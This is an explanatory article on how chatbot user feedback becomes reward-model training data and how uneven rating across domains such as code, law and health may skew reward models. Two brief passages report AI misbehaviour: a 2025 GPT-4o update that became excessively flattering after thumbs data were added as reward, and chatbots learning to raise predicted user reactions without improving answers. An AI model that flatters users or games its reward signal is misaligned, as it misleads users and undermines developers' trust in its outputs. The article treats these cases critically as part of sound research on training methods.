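# Task-mix skew in user feedback and uneven reward model competence across domains

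## How chatbot feedback becomes a reward model

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and gives the answer a numerical score for quality. Companies that build chatbots train reward models on judgements of answers from paid annotators, ordinary users or other AI systems, then use the scores to train the chatbot. The wider method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides it into three steps: developers train a language model that can follow a user's questions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and then optimise the language model by sampling answers and rating them with the reward model.

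Users choose which answers to rate, so the tasks they rate may not match the tasks they bring to the chatbot. If people often rated answers about code but rarely rated answers about tenancy law, a reward model would be trained on many examples of good answers about code and few about tenancy law, and it might score legal answers badly as a result. Whether and how much this happens, and whether it explains why reward models do badly in some subjects, are empirical questions.

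### From a prompt to a training example

In a hypothetical case, a tenant whose landlord has kept the deposit asks a chatbot for a short Python script to calculate the interest owed, and for a letter that demands the money back and cites the relevant law. The script runs, and the letter reads well but cites a statute that no longer applies.

What the developer learns from this depends on what the tenant does next. Perhaps the tenant clicks a thumbs up. That is explicit feedback, a judgement the user gives on purpose, and it attaches to one answer with nothing to compare it to. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, worked with feedback of this form at Meta, where users of the company's chatbot can hold a finger on a message and pick a heart. They labelled each answer 1 if it received a heart and 0 if it did not, and trained a classifier on a million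 such examples to estimate the probability of a heart. (They call hearts "implicit" signals, but a user has to go out of their way to leave one, so by the definition above hearts are explicit.)

The chatbot may instead show the tenant two answers and ask which is better. This vote, also explicit, directly yields a preference pair, which is two answers to one prompt with a label marking the better one. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic had paid crowdworkers chat with a model, choose between two replies at every turn and continue from there, so a typical conversation gave about four pairs. The workers could also rate how strongly they preferred a reply. Bai and colleagues discarded the comparisons with the weakest rating and weighted the rest equally. Consumer products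 collect the same kind of vote. Lambert shows an example from ChatGPT in which the two answers hardly differed in content, so the user's choice would be weak evidence of quality.

The tenant may do neither and simply write back that the letter sounds too aggressive. This is implicit feedback, a judgement inferred from what the user writes next. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, sort it into praise and four kinds of complaint: the user rephrases the request, points out an error, points out an error and explains how to fix it, or asks for something that was missing. At scale, another language model usually does the inferring. The one Liu and colleagues used, GPT-4o-mini, correctly classified only 55% of user turns as positive feedback, negative feedback or no feedback, on conversations the researchers had labelled by hand from start to finish.

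A preference pair also needs a second answer, which a complaint doesn't provide. *WildFeedback* (2024) generated new answers to suit the preferences that users had expressed in real conversations. Liu and colleagues gave a stronger model the request, the disappointing answer and the complaint, and asked it for a better answer. On one of their datasets, an existing reward model scored the new answer above the old one in 89% of comparisons when the complaint was part of the input, but in only 61% when it was not. The tenant, for example, didn't ask for a polite letter at first, so a firm letter may have been a good answer to the original prompt.

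*WildReward* (Peng, Qi et al., 2026) avoids the problem by not using pairs. It used a language model to sort users' follow-up messages into five levels, from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction, then discarded the neutral level and numbered the others 1 to 4. The reward model estimates the probabilities that an answer's grade is above 1, above 2 and above 3, and the answer's score is one plus their sum. For example, estimates of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 give a score of 2.6.

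Each of these routes reduces the tenant's conversation to a prompt, one or two answers and a label. Unless the tenant noticed that the statute was no longer in force, the label does not reflect that error. A thumbs up given for the script also counts in favour of the letter.

### The Bradley-Terry model

The standard way to learn from pairs goes back to a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each item a hidden strength p, a positive number, and sets the chance that a judge prefers A to B at p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). If we write each strength as e raised to a score r, which can be any number, the formula becomes

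P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

In a reward model, r comes from a language model to which developers have added a small final layer. That layer turns the network's internal state at the end of the answer into a single number. Training then looks for the parameters that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Taking the logarithm and changing the sign gives a loss to minimise, averaged over all the pairs in the data:

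loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

This is, as the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts it, logistic regression on reward differences.

Suppose the reward model gives one version of the tenant's letter, A, a score of 1.8 and another version, B, a score of 0.6. The difference is 1.2, and sigmoid(1.2) is 0.77, so the predicted chance that the user prefers A is 77%. If the user chose A, the loss on this pair is −log 0.77, about 0.26. If the user chose B, the loss is −log 0.23, about 1.46. The slope of the loss with respect to the score difference is 0.23 in size if the user chose A and 0.77 if the user chose B, so the unexpected choice pushes the scores more than three times as hard. Two answers with equal scores give a probability of one half and a loss of 0.69, the same as guessing.

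The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to both leaves the probability, the loss and the correction unchanged. Adding a different constant for each prompt would also change nothing, because training never compares answers to different prompts. Scores of 1.8 for a legal letter and 0.6 for a recipe therefore do not show that the letter is better. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that a single score cannot be read as a probability, so using it as a measure of confidence requires a further step that converts scores into probabilities.

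The model also does not allow for ties, and it treats a narrow preference the same as an overwhelming one. Meta's Llama 2 team tried to fix the second problem by requiring a larger score gap when annotators reported a stronger preference, but according to Lambert, the Llama 3 team dropped the idea after the gains shrank at larger scale.

### What developers do with the score

In reinforcement learning, the chatbot answers a large set of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Bai and colleagues used the raw score as the reward, minus a small penalty for drifting from the starting model. They remark that there is no good reason to use the raw score in particular, except that earlier work had done so.

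Developers usually combine user feedback with other reward signals. Han and colleagues combined their heart predictor with a safety model and a helpfulness model, the latter trained with the Bradley-Terry loss on annotators' pairwise preferences. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, while the weight on hearts was 0.1 in one version of the chatbot and 0.3 in another. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a similar mixture for ChatGPT. An update to GPT-4o in April 2025 added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an extra reward signal, among other changes, and the model became so flattering that the company withdrew the update within days. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) keeps its predictors of user reactions out of reinforcement learning and uses them only to help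 rank sampled answers, because a chatbot trained directly on them can learn to raise the predicted reaction without giving better answers.

A skew in user ratings may carry over to the finished chatbot fully, partly, or hardly at all, depending on how much weight the company gives those ratings relative to other training data. Companies seldom publish these weights.

### Accuracy and calibration

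Pairwise accuracy is the share of preference pairs in which the reward model scores the better answer higher. *Prior Constraints-based Reward Model Training for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) defines it as the number of such pairs divided by the total number of pairs in the test set, so the size of the gap between the two scores doesn't affect it.

A model is calibrated when its predicted probabilities match the true frequencies of outcomes (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026, *Calibrated Preference Learning*). For example, among all the pairs where a reward model gives its higher-scored answer a 77% chance of being better, that answer should be better about 77% of the time.

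A reward model can be accurate without being well calibrated, and well calibrated without being accurate. Tripling all the scores of a well-calibrated model keeps the order of every pair, so its accuracy doesn't change. But the score difference for the tenant's pair becomes 3.6, which raises the model's confidence to 97%, even though it is still right on only 77% of pairs like that one. Conversely, a model that gives 55% to one answer in every pair and is right 55% of the time is perfectly calibrated but nearly useless for choosing between answers.

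Accurate reward models also tend to be well calibrated, since the Bradley-Terry loss heavily penalizes confident mistakes. Thies and colleagues found a strong but imperfect correlation between accuracy and calibration across reward models. Bai and colleagues plotted accuracy against score difference and found that models trained only on helpfulness data followed the sigmoid curve closely, while models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly under-confident. They limit the good result to data like the training data, and one of their examples shows why. Their reward model reached 86% accuracy on a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, yet it strongly preferred a fluent account of American presidential elections that contained errors to an answer that admitted ignorance. Anthropic researchers had written the fluent answer by hand, and the reward model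 had trained only on text from language models.

Averages can also hide miscalibration. Thies and colleagues give an example in which the forecast is a 30% chance of rain on two types of day, but it rains on 20% of the first type and 40% of the second. If the two types are equally common, the forecast looks exact when they are pooled. Similarly, a reward model that is well calibrated overall could be over-confident in one subject, such as code, and under-confident in another, such as law.

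### What counts as a domain

A domain is the subject or kind of task a prompt belongs to, such as coding, law or cooking. Subjects and tasks overlap, so one conversation can belong to several domains. The tenant's conversation involves law as a subject and letter drafting as a task, as well as coding. A scheme that allows one label per conversation has to drop two of the three. If it allows several, it will count the same thumbs up three times, including as evidence about legal answers, even though the tenant was only pleased with the script.

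Published schemes classify tasks in different ways. The benchmarks that Peng and colleagues use cover creative writing, mathematics, coding, commonsense reasoning, instruction following and safety, a list that mixes subjects, skills and a standard for judging answers. Law is not on the list, and a legal question could fit under several of its headings. *CharacterFlywheel* divides chats by the user's purpose, such as romantic role-play or image generation.

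How finely to divide domains is also a matter of judgement. A reward model may do badly in a database language and well in a web language, and a single average for "coding" would show neither. But narrower domains leave fewer test pairs in each domain slice, the part of a test set that covers one domain and is scored separately. With 100 pairs and a true accuracy of 75%, the standard error is more than four percentage points, so a modest gap between two such slices may be chance. With 1,600 pairs, the standard error is about one point.

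Sorting tasks into domains is still useful, but the tasks people bring to a chatbot can be compared with the tasks they rate only if both are labeled with the same scheme. If a gap between them disappears under another reasonable scheme, the labels probably caused it.

### The claims to test

The task mix of a set of conversations is the share of each domain in it. The use mix covers all conversations and the rated mix covers only those that carry feedback. A domain's rating rate is the share of its conversations that receive any. With these terms, the hypothesis that skewed feedback produces weak domains comes down to a chain of four claims:

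1. People use chatbots much more for some domains than for others.
2. Rating rates also differ by domain, so the rated mix departs from the use mix.
3. The data that train reward models inherit the difference.
4. The reward model is then less accurate, or less well calibrated, in the domains where its data are thin.

Skewed user feedback may not lead to skewed training data, and skewed training data may not make a reward model much worse in the domains it underrepresents. Developers can pay annotators for judgements in domains where users give little feedback. A reward model also starts as a language model trained on a great deal of legal text, so a few hundred legal comparisons might be enough to teach it what people want from a legal answer.

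A reward model's uneven competence could also have causes other than task-mix skew. It may score legal answers badly because it is too small or lacks the legal knowledge to tell a statute in force from a repealed one. The labels may also be unreliable, since people who ask legal questions often cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one. More ratings from tenants will help if the problem is a shortage of ratings, but if tenants cannot spot a repealed statute, more of their ratings will train the reward model to give high scores to letters that cite it. The cleanest test changes the task mix of the training data while holding model size, the amount of data and label quality fixed.

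## Which tasks appear in rated conversations and which in ordinary use

The best way to compare the tasks in ordinary use with those in rated conversations would be to sort all of one chatbot's conversations into domains under one scheme and see which have feedback. Most public figures instead come from separate websites with different visitors and different labels. These figures can reveal a large gap, as they do for coding, but a small gap could easily come from the difference in labels.

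Published figures only partly support the common view that rated data consists largely of code, maths and role-play, with hardly any questions about law, health or the household.

### Conversations that people rate

Arena is a public website for comparing language models. A visitor types a prompt, two unnamed models answer, and the visitor votes for one answer, for a tie or for "both bad". A vote for one answer yields a preference pair. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* accompanied a release of 140,000 such conversations from 17 April to 25 July 2025. In its breakdown, 25.78% of prompts involved coding, 11.65% creative writing and 6.94% maths.

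The other four labels describe a prompt's form rather than its subject: hard prompts (37.33%), instruction following (21.01%), conversations of several turns (17.76%) and long queries (13.46%). A prompt can have several labels or none, and the seven shares add up to 134%. None of the seven labels covers health, law, cooking, translation or everyday correspondence. A question about how to contest a parking fine might be labeled a hard prompt, or it might get no label.

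The breakdown also leaves out part of the release, because LMArena counted only the first vote of each session, and only on the site's new interface. Visitors there can ask a follow-up question after voting and then vote again, and LMArena wanted to stop long sessions from dominating. One session ran to 118 votes. First votes make up about 70% of the total. Coding's share of the votes available for training a reward model may therefore be higher or lower than 26%, depending on whether people who ask about code tend to keep voting for longer than other visitors.

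A language model labels the prompts by task, and the choice of model can change the measured shares a great deal. LMArena replaced Llama 3 70B with DeepSeek V3 after testing candidates on a small set of prompts, using labels from four large models as the reference. The test measured precision (the share of a model's tags that are correct) and recall (the share of true cases that the model finds). Recall divided by precision gives the number of prompts a model tags for every true case. For instruction following, this ratio was 1.57 for Llama and 0.79 for DeepSeek, so Llama tagged about twice as many of the same prompts. LMArena attributes most of an apparent fall in the share of instruction-following prompts to the switch. The ratio was 0.98 for both models in creative writing, and 1.12 for Llama and 1.08 for DeepSeek in maths, so the choice between them hardly affects those two shares. The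 published test results do not include coding.

A second collection comes from Scale AI, a company that sells human-labelled data. Its contributors can use a chat application with models from many companies for free. The application sometimes shows them two answers and asks for a vote, which they can skip. Gu, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage*, analysed 108,176 prompts that led to such a comparison between May 2024 and November 2025. They also examined 32,535 comparisons about coding tasks. If those belong to the larger set, coding makes up about 30% of it, close to Arena's share. The voters do paid data work for Scale AI, so they are not typical chatbot users.

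Scale could directly compare rated prompts with ordinary ones, because Gu and colleagues also had 583,043 opening prompts from ordinary chats in the same application, where nobody was asked to compare two answers. Their article breaks these down by the user's profession but does not compare them with the prompts that led to a vote.

### What people ask in ordinary use

The most detailed figures for ChatGPT come from *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), a paper by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues at OpenAI, Duke and Harvard. They sampled about 1.1 million conversations on consumer plans between May 2024 and June 2025 and drew one user message from each. GPT-5-mini sorted each message into one of 24 categories, using up to ten earlier messages as context. The group the paper calls Technical Help consists of computer programming (4.2% of messages), mathematical calculation (3%) and data analysis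 (0.4%).

Three groups of tasks accounted for nearly 80% of ChatGPT use. Practical Guidance made up about 29%, including tutoring (10.2% of all messages) and how-to advice (8.5%). Writing fell from 36% in July 2024 to 24% a year later, and about two-thirds of Writing messages asked ChatGPT to edit, translate or summarise text the user had supplied. Seeking Information, which resembles web search, rose from 14% to 24% over the same period. In June 2025, 73% of messages were unrelated to paid work, up from 53% a year earlier.

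Technical Help fell from 12% to about 5% over the year. Chatterji and colleagues suggest that programmers may have moved to tools outside ChatGPT, such as code editors with a built-in model and agents that write code on their own. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* continues the series to September 2026 and also excludes enterprise accounts and Codex, the company's coding agent, so OpenAI warns that the data probably understate business and technical uses. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that 7.8% of messages involved making, analysing or finding images and other media by the second quarter of 2026. The Arena release covers only text conversations, so it has no votes on that part of ChatGPT's use.

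Coding makes up a larger share of conversations on Claude than on ChatGPT. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) used an Anthropic system that automatically groups similar conversations to analyze a million conversations on Claude.ai. Web and mobile app development alone made up more than 10% of them, and coding as a whole made up 15 to 25%. Chatterji and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis from early 2025 in which 33% of work-related Claude conversations concerned programming. They attribute the difference from ChatGPT partly to differences between the two companies' users and partly to Anthropic's decision to count only queries that might involve an occupational task.

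The mix also varies by country. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT* (a different paper with the same main title), paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to export their ChatGPT histories, which contained 202,590 conversations from December 2022 to February 2026. They used OpenAI's 24 categories but labelled whole conversations, based on up to the first five exchanges of each. Technical Help made up 8.5% of conversations overall. Programming was most common in India, at 7.6%, and least common in Brazil. Because participants exported complete histories, the sample isn't limited to conversations they found interesting enough to share. But the researchers recruited through Clickworker, a site for paid online tasks, and two-thirds of the participants were men. They say their figures describe this group and do not estimate national use.

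### Open chat logs

Researchers outside the AI companies long had to rely on public chat logs. ShareGPT was a website where people posted ChatGPT conversations they wanted others to see. LMSYS-Chat-1M contains a million conversations from 2023, when the site now called Arena was new. WildChat gave people free access to OpenAI's models if they agreed to have their chats published, and its largest release has 4.8 million conversations from April 2023 to July 2025.

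In each of these cases, people either used an unusual website or decided to share what they had written. According to Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, this skews the samples towards technical users. Tamkin and colleagues found that coding made up 15 to 25% of conversations in both LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, as it did on Claude.ai. WildChat also has many requests for image-generator prompts, while LMSYS-Chat-1M has more conversations in which people test what a model can do or will refuse to do.

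*How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (Ma, Gero and colleagues, 2026) found much less coding in one part of WildChat, the 37,845 conversations whose metadata gave Australia as the country. Under OpenAI's 24 categories, 6.07% of these conversations were programming, which is much nearer to ChatGPT's 4.2% than to the 15 to 25% that Tamkin and colleagues reported. Some of the difference may be specific to Australia, or to the later dates of the newer WildChat release. Some probably comes from the labels, because each conversation gets only one of 24 narrow categories, and a conversation that involves code could be put in many categories other than programming.

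The Australian conversations are unusual in other ways. Persian was the second most common language, at 11.3%, which is hard to reconcile with Australia's population. Ma and colleagues classed 61.1% of the conversations as work, against 37.3% in OpenAI's global data, but their definition of work includes academic tasks, while Chatterji and colleagues asked only about work or employment. So even this fairly low share of programming comes from conversations that do not represent ordinary use in Australia or elsewhere.

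### The measurements side by side

| Source | Dates | Unit counted | Labels | Coding | Other shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena, rated | April–July 2025 | First vote in each session | Language model, overlapping labels | 25.8% | Creative writing 11.7%, maths 6.9% |
| Gu and colleagues, rated | May 2024–November 2025 | Side-by-side comparison | Coding task or not | About 30% | – |
| Chatterji and colleagues, use | May 2024–June 2025 | One message per conversation | Language model, one of 24 categories | 4.2% | Tutoring 10.2%, how-to advice 8.5%, maths 3%, role-play 0.4% |
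| OpenAI, use | Second quarter of 2026 | Message | Topic classifier | – | Images and other media 7.8% |
| Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, use in India | December 2022–February 2026 | Conversation | The same 24 categories, with separate clustering for health | 7.6% | Health 8.0% |
| Tamkin and colleagues, Claude.ai and two open logs | 2024 and earlier | Conversation | Automatic clustering | 15–25% | – |
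| Ma and colleagues, Australian part of an open log | April 2023–July 2025 | Conversation | The same 24 categories | 6.1% | Translation 9.1%, fiction 8.5% |

### How over-represented is coding?

Coding accounts for 25.78% of Arena's votes and 4.2% of ChatGPT's messages, so its share is about six times as large on Arena.

If both shares came from one chatbot, the ratio would have an exact meaning. Let u be a domain's share of all conversations, r its rating rate, and R the rating rate across the whole chatbot. The domain's share of rated conversations is then

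s = u × r / R, so s / u = r / R.

A ratio of 6.1 would mean that users rate conversations about code at 6.1 times the average rate. The ratio for all other conversations would be 74.22 / 95.8, or 0.77, so a conversation about code would be about eight times as likely to be rated as one about anything else.

Arena's visitors are not a sample of ChatGPT's users, so the 6.1 figure also reflects differences in what the two groups want from a chatbot. People may well come to Arena with programming problems to test the models on, which would give it a large share of coding even if they voted equally often in every domain. Thumbs data from a single product, such as Microsoft's Copilot, are better suited to isolating how often users rate each kind of task.

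The two sets of labels also define coding differently. Arena marks whether a conversation involves any code, while Chatterji and colleagues gave each message one category based on what the user wanted. The tenant's request for a Python script would count as programming under both schemes, but a student's question about why a loop never ends may count as tutoring in the ChatGPT figures. If a fifth of tutoring messages concerned code, coding's share of use would rise from 4.2% to 6.2% and the ratio would fall to 4.1. Counting all of Technical Help as coding, including the maths, would lower the ratio to 3.4.

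The ratio would probably be higher if both sets of figures covered the same dates. Arena's votes come from April to July 2025, near the end of the period that the ChatGPT figures cover, when Technical Help had fallen to about 5% of messages. If programming's share of Technical Help was the same then as over the whole period, programming made up about 2.8% of messages, and the ratio would be about 9.

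The difference in units, votes in one source and messages in the other, probably matters less. Chatterji and colleagues sampled one message per conversation, and LMArena counted one vote per session, so long exchanges get no extra weight in either.

How over-represented coding is in Arena's votes depends most on which chatbot is used to represent ordinary use. Coding's share of Arena's votes is 1.0 to 1.7 times the 15 to 25% that Tamkin and colleagues reported for Claude.ai. Coding is heavily over-represented if the model will serve ChatGPT's consumer users, but perhaps not at all if it will serve Claude.ai's users of 2024. A developer who wants to reweight votes needs the ratio for its own product.

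### Maths, creative writing and role-play

Maths has a 6.94% share in Arena and a 3% share in ChatGPT, a ratio of 2.3. This gap is much less certain than the one for coding, because the ChatGPT category covers mathematical calculation, and much maths homework is probably counted as tutoring instead. If about 40% of tutoring messages concerned maths, the gap would disappear. Chatterji and colleagues do not break tutoring down by subject, but Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found that science, technology, engineering and maths dominated conversations about coursework in the four countries they studied, so maths could plausibly make up a large share of tutoring.

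Creative writing also seems more common in Arena's votes than in ordinary use. Chatterji and colleagues found that fiction was the least common of the five categories within Writing. Fiction and personal writing together made up about a third of Writing, so fiction alone made up less than a sixth. Writing fell from 36% to 24% of all messages, which puts fiction below 6% of messages, and possibly well below. Arena's 11.65% for creative writing is about twice that upper limit, although its label may include poems, slogans or brainstorming that OpenAI's scheme counts elsewhere.

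In the ChatGPT figures, games and role-play made up 0.4% of messages, and relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9%. Chatterji and colleagues contrast this with an earlier estimate by Marc Zao-Sanders, who ranked therapy and companionship as the top use of generative AI. He collected his examples from Reddit, Quora and online articles, where people may be more inclined to write about an intimate conversation with a chatbot than about using one for a spreadsheet.

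Expressive use has grown since then, but most of it does not look like role-play. In Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's data, conversations in which users mainly share feelings, statements or reflections rose from a few percent to about a fifth in every country. One of the two researchers read 100 of these conversations per country and found that in nearly all of them, users also asked for information, advice or help with a task. One user listed symptoms before asking what a newly prescribed medicine does. Depending on the classification scheme, such a conversation could count as expressive, health or both.

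The open logs weakly support the common picture. In the Australian WildChat conversations, the share in OpenAI's Self-Expression category was mostly below 10% until late 2024, then reached 34% in January 2025 and 60% in June. That category includes greetings and chitchat as well as relationships and role-play, and Ma and colleagues do not separate these in their monthly figures, so the rise may consist largely of greetings. Fiction, at 8.48%, is also more common in these conversations than in the ChatGPT figures, and some of it may be role-play.

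Role-play could still make up a large share of use on platforms built for it. But it is a small part of use for a general assistant such as ChatGPT, and LMArena's breakdown has no label that would show its share of votes.

### Health

Health questions are common in ordinary use. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella automatically grouped similar ChatGPT conversations within each country instead of using OpenAI's categories. Health and wellness was the largest group in India (8.0%) and Brazil (9.2%). When they combined related groups into broader themes, health reached 10.1% in India and 17.3% in Brazil. In India, health questions were about as common as programming questions, although the two shares were measured with different methods.

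The global ChatGPT figures are consistent with this. After subtracting tutoring and how-to advice, the other two of Practical Guidance's four categories make up about 9.6% of all messages. These are creative ideation and a category for health, fitness, beauty and self-care. The health category's share cannot exceed that combined figure, and some of its messages will be about skincare or exercise routines and have little to do with medicine.

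The share of health conversations in the Australian study depends heavily on the classification scheme. Ma and colleagues placed only 35 conversations under healthcare, about 0.1% of the Australian log, but they counted only conversations that explicitly referred to something Australian, which most questions about a headache would not. When they matched work-related conversations to a US government list of work activities, "developing care or treatment plans" ranked third, at 7.6% of the labeled conversations, which is about 1,600 conversations or 4.3% of the whole log.

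The common picture is therefore wrong about ordinary use. It may be right about rated conversations, but we cannot confirm this from the published breakdowns, because LMArena has no health label and Gu and colleagues do not report what share of their votes involve health.

Gu and colleagues report that people with healthcare jobs wrote 11.02% of the health prompts in Scale's application. The share was about a quarter for prompts on surgery and for those on severe psychiatric disorders, but only 2.54% for those on sleep and fatigue. A single health label would combine all these topics, so votes on answers about sleep could make up most of the health data that a developer relies on for answers about surgery.

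### Law, civic matters and the household

The evidence on law is thinner, partly because OpenAI's 24 categories don't include it. The tenant's demand letter would count as personal writing, and a question about notice periods as specific information or how-to advice. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella make the same criticism, that a category such as Seeking Information can contain anything from a legal clarification to celebrity trivia.

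Ma and colleagues come closest to a count, sorting 1,288 conversations with an explicit Australian reference into domains. Law and government accounted for 144 (11.18%), on topics such as privacy law, tax and complaints to regulators. Another 208 concerned consumer services, including warranty disputes and refunds, 43 concerned housing and 12 concerned immigration. These four domains total 407 conversations, about 1.1% of the Australian log.

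This figure is probably too low for legal and civic questions as a whole. The language model that selected the conversations had instructions to leave out doubtful cases, and a user who asks about a contract without naming a country would not appear. But some of the 407 are only about product prices or house-hunting, so the figure is not a precise measure of legal questions.

Legal and policy professionals wrote only 3.73% of the legal prompts in Scale's application. They wrote 16.58% of the prompts about court pleadings and briefs and 1.52% of those about visas and citizenship. Gu and colleagues rated 50.7% of the professionals' legal prompts as highly difficult, a much higher share than for other users. Ratings of legal answers in such an application would therefore come mostly from people outside the profession, on easier questions than professionals ask.

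The study does not give separate figures for civic tasks such as registering to vote or claiming a benefit. It reports a figure only for a related but different subject, current affairs, which was the second-largest group of conversations in Nigeria, at 7.0%.

Household tasks also fall into several categories. How-to advice, at 8.5% of ChatGPT messages, must include a good deal of cleaning, repair and gardening, but it also covers matters outside the home. Seeking Information has one category for cooking and recipes and another for shopping for products. LMArena's breakdown has no equivalent for any of these categories.

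Researchers could fill many of these gaps with public data. LMArena's release includes the full text of every conversation, and Chatterji and colleagues published the instructions they gave the model that categorized ChatGPT conversations. Applying those instructions to Arena's rated conversations would show their task mix under the same labels, although law would need its own category. Cost is unlikely to be an obstacle, since Tamkin and colleagues estimated that their more elaborate analysis costs $48.81 per 100,000 conversations.

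## How rating and filtering change the task mix

Users rate some kinds of answer more often than others. Developers then discard some of those ratings, and researchers who combine several datasets change the proportions again. Each step can move the task mix in the training data further from the mix in actual use, or closer to it.

### The selection formula

The earlier comparison of Arena with ChatGPT used the formula s = u × r / R, where s is a domain's share of rated conversations, u is its share of use, r is its rating rate, and R is the chatbot's average rating rate.

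In an invented example, a chatbot has 100,000 conversations, including 5,000 about code and 2,000 about law. Users rate 4% of the conversations about code, 1% of those about law and 2% of all conversations. The developer then has 2,000 rated conversations, including 200 about code and 20 about law. Code's share rises from 5% of all conversations to 10% of rated ones, while law's falls from 2% to 1%. There are 2.5 times as many conversations about code as about law, but ten times as many rated ones.

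Filtering changes the mix in the same way. If the developer's quality checks keep 80% of the ratings on code and 50% of those on law, 160 code ratings and 10 law ratings remain, and the ratio grows to 16 to 1. Together, the fourfold difference in rating rates and the 1.6-fold difference in the share of ratings kept make the original ratio more than six times as large.

Only the relative rates affect the mix. If a pop-up doubled the rating rate in every domain, the developer would have twice as many legal ratings, but law's share would stay at 1%. The number of ratings can still matter more than the share. With ten million conversations at the same rates, the developer would collect 2,000 legal ratings, which might be enough.

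How often people rate depends heavily on how a product asks. Ferreira, Tavares and colleagues (2026), in *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution*, studied 30,000 conversations with an assistant that guided Alexa users through recipes and DIY jobs. It asked for a rating from 1 to 5 at the end, and users gave one in 16.7% of conversations. Feedback is rarer where nobody asks for it. *WildFeedback* found feedback in the text of only 38,992 of about 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations, which Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback by Design*, cite as evidence that people rarely comment on answers. Sharma and colleagues then built a chat interface with six aids to giving feedback, and the 20 people who tested it gave more and better feedback than they did with ChatGPT's interface. A developer could therefore change the mix of tasks that get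 rated by asking for ratings more often in some domains.

### Thumbs on Microsoft's Copilot

Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft had the data to measure rating rates by task. In *Working with AI*, they drew two samples of US conversations with the free Bing Copilot chatbot from January to September 2024. The first was a uniform sample of about 100,000 conversations. The second was a uniform sample of 100,000 conversations in which the user had left at least one thumbs up or thumbs down.

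GPT-4o sorted the conversations using O*NET, a database sponsored by the US Department of Labor that breaks occupations down into tasks and activities. It compared each conversation with 332 work activities, such as researching healthcare issues or purchasing goods, and could assign as many as applied. On average it found about three activities in what the user wanted and six in what the chatbot did. These labels are rough. On 195 conversations that people had also labelled, GPT-4o's agreement with them was about 0.40 on the kappa scale, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. People agreed with one another at about 0.51.

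Tomlinson and colleagues ranked activities by the share of their feedback that was positive, including only activities that appeared in at least 1% of the conversations that users rated with a thumbs up or down. Of the fifteen activities with the highest positive share, six involved researching health, culture, law, policy or society, four involved evaluating or buying goods and services, and two involved writing and editing. Of the fifteen with the lowest, five involved visual design and five involved data analysis.

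The share of ratings that are positive doesn't measure how often users rate. Users might give a thumbs up nearly every time they rate legal research yet hardly ever rate it. The 1% threshold means that each of the six research activities appeared in at least 1,000 conversations rated with a thumbs up or down, so Copilot's rated data contained a fair amount about health, law and public affairs. Some of these conversations may have touched on law only in passing, since the model assigned several activities to most of them.

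Tomlinson and colleagues left thumbs ratings out of most of their analysis because they expected strong selection bias in which users rate which tasks. They measured use from the uniform sample and used the sample of rated conversations only to calculate the share of positive ratings. Their main measure of success was a language model's judgement of whether Copilot had completed the user's task, which they could obtain for every conversation. Across activities, the correlation between this completion rate and the share of positive ratings was above 0.75.

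That correlation does not show that the mix of rated tasks matches the mix of all tasks. It compares success rates activity by activity, and it could be just as high if users rated visual design ten times as often as legal research. It also comes from averages over many conversations, which cancel out much of the error. Tomlinson and colleagues cite a separate check on WildChat, the open log of chats with OpenAI's models, in which the completion classifier's agreement with human judges was 0.29 on one comparison and 0.12 on another, while the judges' agreement with one another was only 0.25.

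An activity's rating rate relative to the average is its share of the thumbed sample divided by its share of the uniform sample. The published data do not seem to allow this calculation, because Tomlinson and colleagues released figures for each activity but withheld the conversations for legal and privacy reasons, and the activity shares they define come only from the uniform sample. Microsoft could make the calculation possible by publishing each activity's share of the thumbed sample. The overall rating rate would still be unknown, because the two samples are the same size by design.

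The share of positive ratings also determines how many bad answers are in a reward model's training data. In the invented example, the developer had 20 ratings on legal answers. If 90% of them were thumbs up, only two would mark a legal answer as bad. A method that starts from complaints and generates better answers would have two legal examples.

### Ratings of answers that users cannot check

Copilot users may have rated health and law answers favorably because the answers were good, or because they did not notice the mistakes. Users can see at once that a picture shows the wrong thing, and often that a chart does not fit the data, but a tenant who receives a letter citing a repealed statute sees only that it is well written. The completion classifier does not show which explanation is right, because its language model assessed each conversation from its text without looking up the law.

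Invented numbers can illustrate how much users' ability to check answers matters. Suppose a chatbot answers 80% of both coding and legal questions correctly, and users give a thumbs up to 90% of the correct answers they rate. Programmers run the code, so they give a thumbs up to only 20% of the wrong answers. People with legal questions can seldom tell when an answer is wrong, so they give a thumbs up to 80% of the wrong answers.

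| | Chance the answer is correct before any rating | After a thumbs up | After a thumbs down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 80% | 95% | 33% |
| Law | 80% | 82% | 67% |

A thumbs up on a legal answer is only weak evidence that the answer is correct. Most legal answers with a thumbs down are also correct, because correct answers are much more common than incorrect ones. The ratings still reflect whether people liked the answer's tone or found it easy to follow, so a developer could use them to train a model's style.

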